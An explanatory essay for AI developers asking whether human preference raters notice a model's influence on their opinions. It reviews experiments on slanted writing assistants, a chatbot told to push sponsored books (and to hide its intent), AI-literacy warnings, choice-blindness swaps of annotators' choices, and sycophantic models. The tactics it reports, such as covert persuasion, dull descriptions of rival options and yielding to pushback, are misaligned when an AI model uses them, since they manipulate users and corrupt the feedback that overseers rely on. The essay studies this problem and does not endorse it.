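Cornish was useful because hardly anyone knew about him. With famous events, there is usually no uninformed group to compare with. In *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,011 people to one of the two formats and asked about Trump's 2023 indictment over classified documents, which more than nine in ten Americans had heard about. In the change format, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump in the primary, and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual format, Republican primary voters put their chance of voting for him at 64.1% on average, and thought it would have been 65.7% without the indictment. The change format therefore suggested that the indictment had helped him, while the counterfactual format suggested that it had slightly hurt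 him.

Among people who did not plan to vote in either primary, the formats gave much more similar results. This supports the response-substitution explanation, because people with no strong view of Trump have little to express when asked about something else. But Barari and colleagues had no experiment to show which format was right. They warn that answering two nearly identical questions in a row may lead people to repeat their first answer or stay close to it. In the counterfactual format, 69% of Republican primary voters gave the same number twice when asked about their vote. Some presumably believed the indictment had made no difference, and others may just have wanted to finish the survey.

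A year later, researchers were able to compare both formats with actual changes in opinion. They were re-interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans every four weeks, and one round was under way on May 30, 2024, when a New York jury found Trump guilty of falsifying business records. About 38% of the panel answered before the verdict and the rest after it. Among people who had backed Trump in the previous round, support for him was 1.5 percentage points higher in the group interviewed after the verdict, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

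Both formats gave a different impression. In the direct questions, asked after the verdict, about 60% of these supporters said it had made them much more likely to vote for him. The researchers calculated that these answers, taken at face value, implied a gain of about 6 points. In the counterfactual questions, asked four weeks earlier, about 10% of his supporters said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him, which implied a loss of 8 to 10 points.

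About two-thirds of those conditional supporters still backed Trump in the next round before the verdict. If their predictions had been right, almost none would have backed him after it, but their support did not fall detectably. They had also been less reliable supporters in earlier rounds, so they were probably expressing weak support through a question about something else, a problem close to the one the counterfactual format was meant to solve.

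There are two reasons not to dismiss the format on this evidence. First, comparing opinions before and after the verdict misses any change people had already made because they expected a conviction. The researchers checked this by looking at supporters who had not expected one, and found no drop there either. Second, and more important for raters, the panel members predicted their reaction to something that had not happened. A rater would instead look back and try to imagine not having read the model's answers, and the Trump panel did not test how well people do that.

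### A question for raters

Developers should therefore be wary of asking raters "Did the model's answers change your view of rent control?" A rater who says yes may be a strong supporter of rent control who wants to express that support. Another may say yes because influence seems plausible, like the students who blamed the power saw. A rater who says no may have misremembered their earlier opinion, or may know that it changed and credit their own thinking for the change. A developer who discards the ratings of everyone who says yes could lose many unaffected raters and keep many affected ones.

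It would be better to begin with the rater's current opinion, on a scale from 0 for complete opposition to rent control to 100 for complete support. After some unrelated questions, to make it harder to repeat the first number automatically, the developer could ask:

> Imagine that you had spent the past six weeks rating this model's answers on other subjects, and had never seen its answers about rent control. Imagine also that everything else in those weeks had happened as it did. What number would you give for your view of rent control today?

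The wording specifies what to imagine in place of the rent-control answers, so that raters don't each invent their own comparison. It includes the word "today" so that raters don't simply recall the view they held six weeks ago. It leaves out any question of whether the rater was influenced, because some people might take that as an accusation.

The question is more useful when raters are also asked to recall their original opinion. Suppose a group of raters averaged 40 at the start and 70 after six weeks. They recall starting at 50, and think they would now be at 64 if they had never seen the model's answers about rent control. They acknowledge 20 points of a 30-point change, so their noticed share is about two-thirds, but they credit the model with only 6 points.

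Suppose also that the developer randomly assigned other raters to different subjects, and that their average view of rent control is now 45. The model's answers then account for about 25 points, of which the raters acknowledge 6, or roughly a quarter. They noticed most of the change in their views but attributed most of it to something other than the model. If the developer had asked only for their original opinion, they would have seemed fairly aware of the model's effect on them.

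## How much of an AI's influence its users noticed

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have measured how much AI writing assistants, shopping chatbots and financial advisers influenced people, and asked those people whether they had noticed. None of the participants was a preference rater, but like raters they made judgements with a model's text in front of them. Raters know that a model wrote what they are reading, whereas in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about a fifth of some 2,000 participants gave the wrong answer when asked whether their search results had included an AI summary.

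### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion, ask for a new one or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to another that it is bad.

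The participants then answered the question themselves in a survey:

| | No | Neutral | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant argued that social media is bad | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| No assistant | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Assistant argued that social media is good | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The two assistants moved average opinion by 0.19 and 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual conventions. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and about one in four accepted nothing at all, so most had not simply pasted in the model's text.

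The researchers also asked users how far they agreed that the assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Among people whose opinion the model contradicted, 52% agreed and 30% disagreed. Among those whose opinion it supported, 80% agreed and 10% disagreed. When asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument", 20% of the people it contradicted agreed, as did 34% of those it supported and 23% of those in between.

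Many of the answers about balance were wrong. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested argued for its assigned side, as did 62% of its endings to sentences that participants had begun. Some people may have agreed because the suggestions were reasonable. The answers about influence are much harder to check.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) is a larger study by some of the same authors. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing.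 A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

People who used the assistant finished nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its words also moved towards its position. These users were not a random group, because they chose whether to accept its words. But in the earlier study, the people who accepted least tended to disagree with the model, so these users probably had not simply favoured testing from the start.

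The fixed list had a weaker effect than the assistant, which suggests that writing an essay around the model's suggestions influences people more than only reading its arguments. Dissonance and self-perception theory would both predict this. Raters mostly read, so the fixed list is the better guide to how a model might influence them, although some rating tasks also ask for written reasons.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some of them wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Unlike those who wrote alone, they moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of the people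 with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Dolan reports that most of them denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

### How many people must have changed

Opinions moved and most people denied any influence, but the people whose opinions moved may not be the ones who denied it, so these results don't show that most people were wrong about themselves.

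In the social media experiment, the assistant that praised social media raised the share answering "yes" from 35% to 45%. This could have happened with only ten people in every hundred changing their answer, eight from "no" to "yes" and two from "neutral" to "yes". If nobody moved more than one step, it would have taken 18. Between 20% and 34% of the assistants' users agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, while 45% to 59% disagreed. The people who changed their answer could all have been in either group, so these percentages don't show whether they noticed the assistant's influence.

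The real number was probably higher than ten, because an answer of "no", "neutral" or "yes" hides small movements. The later study used a finer scale, but its averages don't show how many people moved either. The most anyone can move on a scale from 1 to 5 is four points, so an average shift of nearly half a point means that at least about one person in eight moved. Few people move that far in a single essay. If everyone who moved did so by one point, nearly half of the group must have moved, and a majority that denied being influenced would probably have included some of them. This is a reasonable guess about the denials, but the averages can't confirm the one-point assumption it depends on.

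Participants who reported being influenced may also have been wrong. In the social media experiment, such reports were most common among participants whose opinion the model supported. These participants accepted more suggestions, so the model probably supplied some of their arguments, but it may have had little effect on their conclusion. Because the statement used the word "inspired", someone could also agree with it if the assistant had only given them a good example for a point they already meant to make.

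A "no" about the assistant's influence is also ambiguous. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* describes participants in the 2026 study as tending not to notice that their thinking had changed, but some who answered "no" may have noticed the change and credited it to writing the essay.

The social media experiment contains some better evidence. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because they worried that people would feel committed to the ones they gave. They asked at the end what participants had believed before the discussion. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar, but the opinions they remembered differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant. As in the spanking experiments, what people had just read changed what they remembered believing.

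This allows a rough estimate of the noticed share. If the 14% is the gap between people with an assistant and people without one, whose current opinions differed by about 20% of a standard deviation, then

noticed share = (0.20 − 0.14) / 0.20 ≈ 0.3

If the change is instead measured as the gap between the two assistants' groups, whose current opinions were about 41% of a standard deviation apart, people noticed about two-thirds of it. Both calculations assume that the two questions used comparable scales, and the margins of error are wide, with around 500 people in each group. The lower figure is close to the quarter to a third that students acknowledged in the spanking experiments. By either estimate, people failed to notice part of the change, which could not be established from the percentages of people who denied being influenced.

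The 2026 study has an earlier opinion from each person, so a researcher can test this more directly by checking whether those who moved towards the model were more or less likely to admit its influence than those who didn't. Some people will appear to have moved only because they answer a little differently each time, and the group that wrote alone shows how many to expect.

### Books that a chatbot had reason to recommend

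An experiment with a much larger effect gives a clearer answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", without telling the readers. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and a reader with no outside influence would choose one about 20% of the time.

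Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version of the chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

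| | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed steering | Named books that really were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

The last column shows what share of the books named by people who noticed steering were sponsored. On the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely above chance.

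These figures do show that people missed the influence. Of every 100 people who talked to the persuading chatbot, about 34 more chose a sponsored book than with the neutral one. At least 34 people must therefore have made a different choice because of the persuasion, and only about 22 noticed any steering. Even if everyone who noticed was also one of those it moved,

unnoticed influence ≥ (61.2 − 26.8) − 22.3 = 12.1

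so at least 12 people in 100 took a book they would not otherwise have taken and did not notice that the chatbot was pushing it. That is about a third of those it moved, and the gap is too large to put down to chance. The true share is likely to be higher, since some of the people who noticed the steering presumably resisted it or wanted the book anyway.

The same calculation doesn't show that anyone in the social media study was influenced without noticing, because the minimum number of people who moved was smaller than the number who reported influence. It doesn't show this for the chatbot that hid its intentions either. That chatbot moved at least 14 people in 100, and 14.6 in 100 noticed something, so everyone it moved could have noticed, though this seems unlikely. It is much harder to prove that people missed a weak influence than a strong one, even if they are equally oblivious to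 both, and a single rating session probably influences a rater only weakly.

The people who noticed the steering were usually right about its direction. Four out of five of the books they named were sponsored, compared with one in five if they had guessed. When the chatbot described books neutrally, the few who reported bias were much less accurate, presumably because there was less to notice. If raters behave the same way, a developer should take seriously a rater's report that a model keeps pushing a certain view, and shouldn't be reassured when the other raters say nothing.

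The chatbots' tactics may help explain why so few people noticed the influence. The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored books, often with superlatives, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding warnings to the other books or giving them short, flat descriptions. Salvi and colleagues did not control which tactics a chatbot used, so these associations may not be causal. Readers can easily see that a description is gushing, but to recognise that one is unfairly dull, they need to know what a fair one would have included. Raters who rely on a model's account of a subject they don't know would face the same difficulty.

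### Warnings, labels and debriefings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants that the assistant was biased before they wrote with it, and told others straight afterwards. Neither message detectably reduced the change in opinion. A warning ought to have helped if people miss an influence because nobody has told them to look for it.

The online shop produced a similar result. One version of the persuading chatbot came with a warning that it would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a label. Of the people who used this version, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning and labels. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warning and labels.

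The labels improved detection. Salvi and colleagues scored each participant by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias. The average score rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. This is surprisingly low for books with a visible label, and the researchers suspect that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have answered "no" because they didn't consider an openly labelled promotion to be bias.

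Telling the chatbot to conceal its intentions had larger effects, lowering the score to 9.5% and the share of people who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%. To be less obvious, the chatbot gave up some of its most effective methods, such as neglecting the other books and tailoring its pitch to the reader. A model that hides its persuasion may therefore have to be less persuasive, at least with the methods available to these models in early 2026.

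After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them choose again. In all three versions with a persuading chatbot, including the one with labels, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted it. Most participants stood by their choice after learning how the chatbot had steered them, so telling raters at the end of a project that the model was slanted may not restore their earlier views.

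Warnings can reduce an AI's influence in some settings. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds about housing policy or one of fifteen other political topics. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a margin of error from about 37% to 59%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference.

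The true reduction in persuasion may have been larger. The chatbot argued against anyone with a firm opinion, so some of the measured change was regression to the mean, which no warning can prevent. But people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to report that they changed their minds, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a survey experiment on common economic misconceptions, also found that people resist a model more when they think it has an agenda.

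The results may differ because people can discount a chatbot's arguments, which clearly come from the chatbot. A writing assistant's suggestions end up in the user's essay or set its direction, and a warning about the assistant gives people no reason to distrust their own sentences. This would fit the finding that the assistant had a stronger effect than the fixed list. It would not explain why the labels failed in the online shop, where the recommendations also clearly came from the chatbot. But the shoppers had little reason to resist, since they wanted a book and the sponsored ones were as good as the others. No experiment has compared these settings directly.

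Raters read arguments that are clearly the model's, so a warning may protect them better than it protected the essay writers. It could also make them resist true claims. If they became suspicious of every confident answer, they would be harder to influence but worse at rating. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they tested only a chatbot that was trying to persuade. They note that researchers still need to test whether such warnings preserve the benefits of accurate information.

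A warning can also reduce an influence without making people more aware of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested several ways to protect people from manipulative design tricks, known as "dark patterns", in conversations with an AI system. A warning shown at the moment of manipulation reduced how many people complied, but it did not measurably increase how often people flagged the manipulation or how aware of it they said they were afterwards. The study had about 150 people across five conditions, so it could have missed a moderate increase. But a developer who tests a warning by asking raters whether they notice more may reject one that works. The developer may also adopt one that changes little except what raters notice, as the labels in the online shop suggest.

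### What a group's answers can reveal

So far, people's reports have looked like a poor guide to what influenced them. These reports are a better guide when averaged over large groups. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first of two studies, the researchers varied the model and the type of conversation across 15 conditions. For each condition, they compared the average effect on support for the petition with how strongly participants agreed that they had learned something new.

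The correlation was 0.87 across the 15 conditions and 0.85 in the second study, which compared eight strategies of persuasion. Both figures are imprecise because they come from so few data points, and the second is roughly compatible with anything from 0.36 to 0.97. Even so, the two studies agree, and a developer could apparently have found out which of several models was changing opinions most by asking people how much they had learned.

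The question was about learning, however, and people can answer it correctly without noticing any change in their opinion, as the bussing students seem to have done. Reported learning was also not clearly related to what people did. The chatbots increased actual signing of the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, but across the same conditions, the correlations between reported learning and this effect were −0.15 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. Picking the better of two answers is different from signing a petition, so it is unclear which of these results would apply to raters' choices.

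In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, a study of financial advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked directly about influence. They had 240 people with investing experience rank three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, and afterwards ranked the companies again. For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, income and values.

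This personal approach raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also raised people's average rating of how much the chatbot had influenced them, from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. So people felt more influenced, on average, when the chatbot changed more rankings. They did not rate its advice as any more correct or trustworthy, so they weren't just rating it higher on everything. They also had an advantage over the participants in most of the earlier studies because they didn't need to remember their original ranking. The screen showed it next to the chatbot's while they talked.

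None of this shows that any particular person's report was accurate. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 raters each. Model A changes the views of 20 raters and model B changes the views of 60. When the developer asks who was influenced, 20 of model A's raters and 60 of model B's say yes. The totals match, but the raters who say yes may not be the ones whose views changed.

| | Changed, said yes | Changed, said no | Unchanged, said yes | Unchanged, said no |
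|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Model B | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |

In each group, the share of raters who said their views had changed matched the share whose views had actually changed. But in the group with model A, a fifth of the raters whose views had changed said yes, and so did a fifth of those whose views had not. With model B, three-fifths of the raters in both categories said yes. Once the developer knows which model a rater read, the rater's answer adds no information about whether that rater's views changed.

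This could easily happen if raters judged the model instead of themselves. If Model B's answers were full of striking facts, a rater might reasonably suppose that those facts had some effect, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Averaging also makes group figures more accurate because individual errors cancel out. One person's careless answer can ruin the comparison for that person but hardly affects the average of several hundred.

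A developer could still use such reports to decide which model needs a closer look. To decide which raters' judgements to discount, the reports would have to show accurately who within a group was influenced more, and the evidence for this is weaker. In the financial study, people whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's moved further towards it, with a correlation of 0.40. Part of this was inevitable, since people who already agreed with the chatbot had no room to move closer, but those who started further away also changed their ranking more often and became more willing to invest in the option it ranked first. How influenced people felt was barely related to their starting distance, with a correlation of 0.12 that could be chance. Rahman and colleagues found that feelings of influence matched movement better when they compared people by expertise. Less experienced investors felt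 more influenced and also tended to move more, although the difference in movement was not reliable after correction for the number of tests.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) came closer to checking reports case by case. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, and asked for their opinion of the product after each piece of information. Participants then ranked the sources by how helpful they were. The sources they ranked higher tended to have changed their opinions more, but the correlation was only about 0.23, so the rankings accounted for around 5% of the variation in influence.

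The errors tended to favor the reviews. The AI summary moved people more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%. The ranking agreed with the measured influence in about two-thirds of cases, while naming the reviews every time would have been right in roughly 72%, depending on how ties are counted. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants because they were asked about helpfulness, and a shopper can be moved by a harsh summary and still reasonably think the reviews were more useful.

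The procedure in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) would allow a fairer test. Its 304 participants each judged 24 statements, some factual and some opinion. They marked their belief on a slider, read an AI response and moved the slider again, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI had influenced their decision. Their earlier answer stayed marked on the slider, so forgetting it cannot explain any mistakes about the AI's influence. Because each person did this many times, a researcher can check whether they reported more influence on the statements where they moved the slider further. A developer could run the same exercise with raters in under an hour. It would need some extra trials in which raters move the slider a second time without reading anything, to measure how much their answers vary when no model has influenced them.

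## Annotators whose choices were secretly swapped

The people who used writing assistants and chatbots had to notice an influence on their opinions. It should be much easier for people to notice that an answer presented as their own choice is the one they just rejected. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether they notice such a swap, using the kind of comparison task that raters do. Psychologists in Sweden first tried the method with photographs and a card trick.

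### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

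Participants spotted 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting the suspicions they mentioned afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They did somewhat better when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were less alike. The researchers called this choice blindness.

People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been a reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had actually picked. One person, shown a solemn-looking woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled. Nisbett and Wilson mostly had to compare groups to show that people's explanations were wrong, but a swap can show that a single person's explanation is false.

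In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions, which people might be expected to remember better than which of two strangers they preferred. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). A slip of paper hidden on the clipboard then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, they immediately noticed 34% of the reversals of general moral principles and 49% of those on current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. People with stronger opinions noticed more reversals, but still missed 31% of them when they had marked 1 or 9.

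How many changes people notice also depends on how the experimenter makes them. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected only 12% of the altered answers in a paper survey, but 41% in a second experiment on a computer. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible explanation is that people know computers malfunction and don't expect a paper form to change seconds after they fill it in. If so, people decide whether an answer is theirs partly by judging how likely a mistake is, not only by remembering what they said.

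### The same trick with AI answers

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each picked the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After each of ten choices, Wu showed the participant one answer on a new page, told them they had picked it as the better one, and asked why. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't label the answer A or B or show the other one, so participants could recognise the swap only by remembering what they had picked.

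The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's count 91% went undetected. Of the 50 annotators, 39 never objected. Wu gives a margin of error from 86% to 94%, but this treats the swaps as independent. The true margin is wider because the same 11 people made all 18 objections.

One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant picked the answer explaining that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning, and that people may have carried an association with Venus over to Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and said they had chosen it because of the remark about brightness.

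Most participants did not accept the swap as clearly as this one did. Wu had AI models sort all 200 explanations by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand.

| What the explanation did | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% | Said that this was not the answer they had selected |
| Described the substituted answer | 21% | Praised a list of steps that only this answer contained |
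| Described the answer originally picked | 34.5% | Praised details about Columbus that were missing from the displayed answer |
| Was too vague to tell | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 91% figure therefore includes people in quite different situations. Some described the substituted answer, so the reason they gave could not have been behind their choice. Others described their original answer and still knew what they had picked and why. This second group, and some of those who gave vague explanations, may have written their reasons from memory without rereading the page. If so, they missed the swap because they didn't check the displayed answer, which doesn't show that they were unaware of their own views.

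Many participants may also have had only weak preferences, which would give them little reason to object when their choices were swapped. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who had never objected described the swapping. Counting the 11 who had objected, 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. But the people who described the swapping in the questionnaire had let most of the swaps in their own choices pass without comment. Wu concludes that people missed swaps even when they were aware of the manipulation.

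Wu also tested 15 AI models that a developer might use in place of human raters, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Unlike the human participants, the models could still see their first reply. When that reply gave only the choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every error. When Wu instead stated a model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time, which is a form of sycophancy. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

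### Training on reversed labels

The swaps did not themselves produce bad training data, because participants had already made their choices and a developer's record of them would have been correct. But a software fault could reverse the records, and the raters might not catch it. *Aligning to Illusions* mentions a comparable fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A scoring error affected so many ratings that correcting them changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the error only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

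To measure the harm from wrong labels, Wu randomly reversed between 0 and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the results. Wu then measured the models' reward margin, which is the average difference in score between the answer people preferred and the one they rejected, and their pairwise accuracy, which is the share of new pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score.

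The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa, a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were reversed for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion. Accuracy hardly changed at first. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed, then dropped to chance at 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that 10% of the labels were reversed.

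The Bradley-Terry model explains much of the difference between the two measures. If raters prefer answer A with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, A wins in the data with probability

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

With a score gap of 3, p is about 0.95. Reversing 16% of the labels gives a p′ of 0.81, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, less than half the original. But A still wins more often than B, as it will whenever fewer than half of the labels are reversed. With enough data, random errors therefore shrink the gap between the answers without changing their order.

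A reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable, so a halved margin doesn't mean it has become half as useful. But real datasets are limited, and some answers did change order. With 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked about 11% of pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, it ranked about 20% differently. Accuracy fell by much less because the original version was right on only about two-thirds of pairs, so some of the changes corrected its mistakes.

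For each of 200 prompts, a language model then wrote 64 answers, and Wu used each reward model to select the answer it scored highest. Wu scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. The answers selected by that model scored 0.335 higher than a random answer, and this gain shrank as more labels were reversed. At 50% the gain was zero, as expected, because labels reversed half the time contain no information about what people prefer.

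Every reward model gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. Wu describes this as an illusion of improvement. The increase is unavoidable, since the highest of 64 scores will on average be higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are random. A developer therefore can't use the scores a reward model gives its own picks to tell whether it is working.

It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of the test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. When Wu reversed the 30% with the largest margins, DeBERTa changed its preference on only 23%. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. This is true of correct labels, because the model learns little from a pair it already separates clearly.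 But a clear pair with a reversed label should push the model further in the wrong direction than a reversed close pair would, so the explanation seems incomplete.

If the result holds up, it is bad news for developers, because people are more likely to accept a swap when their preference is weak. The errors raters miss would be concentrated in the pairs where they do the most damage. If a model had persuaded the raters, the missed errors would probably fall in much the same pairs, since weak preferences are easier to change than strong ones. Persuasion would also tend to push raters in the same direction, unlike Wu's random reversals.

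### From a missed swap to a changed preference

A rater who misses a swap fails to notice that someone has misreported their choice. But if a model has gradually changed a rater's view of rent control, the rater picks the answer they now prefer and the developer records it correctly, so there is no error for the rater to notice.

The experimenter deliberately gave Wu's participants false information about their choice, and they couldn't compare the two answers to check it. Raters don't normally face this obstacle, and Wu notes that professional rating tools often keep both answers on screen. The 91% is therefore not an estimate of how many raters would miss a change in their own opinions. It isn't a minimum either, even though the participants had made their choices only seconds earlier and raters' opinions may change over several weeks.

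The swaps are more relevant if people who accept one go on to prefer what they were given. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 40 people, then had them choose between the same pairs again with no swaps. People picked the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap in the first round, and 57% of the time when there had been one. After swaps they had not noticed, they picked the same face 44% of the time, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time.

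The 44% figure may exaggerate the effect of missing a swap, because people with weak preferences are more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently the second time. The comparison between 93% and 57% avoids this problem by including every swap, noticed or not.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found a similar effect on political opinions. In two experiments at a Swedish university, 372 people used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with 12 proposals, such as putting the state back in charge of schools. The software secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Participants then went over these two answers with an experimenter and could press a button to change them, but they corrected only about half.

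Some participants only had to confirm each answer, while others also had to explain it. Everyone rated the proposals again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. The table combines both experiments and shows how far, on average, people moved towards an altered answer they had accepted.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
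| Confirmed and explained it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

Here too, people with weaker opinions may have been more likely to accept the altered answers. A fairer test compares all altered answers with all unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which to alter. In that comparison, opinions moved about 12 points within minutes, and 5 to 7 points of the change remained after a week. The effect may not last in every setting. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swapped faces changed people's preferences shortly afterwards, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect was gone a week later.

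People who explained their answers shifted their views more, which is relevant to rating tasks that ask for written reasons. If the tool displays the wrong answer, asking the rater to justify it could shift their views further toward it. The reasons need not be long, since people who spent more time explaining an altered answer they had accepted did not shift detectably further.

These experiments show that people can miss a false report of their choice and then change their preferences to match it. The experiments measured how far preferences shifted, but not how much of the shift people noticed. Participants moved towards an opinion they believed they already held, without anyone arguing for it, which is not how a model normally changes someone's views.

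### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

People who don't object to a swap may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this by asking 41 people to choose between colour photographs on a computer and swapping eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps when they explained their choices. The researchers then revealed the trick, showed participants all the pairs and asked which had involved a swap. They picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs.

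Another 23 people did the same task with black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember. They later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Across both experiments, people identified about two-thirds of the unreported swaps. Some may have worked out the answer afterwards from their own tastes, but this seems unlikely to explain the high accuracy with the colour photographs.

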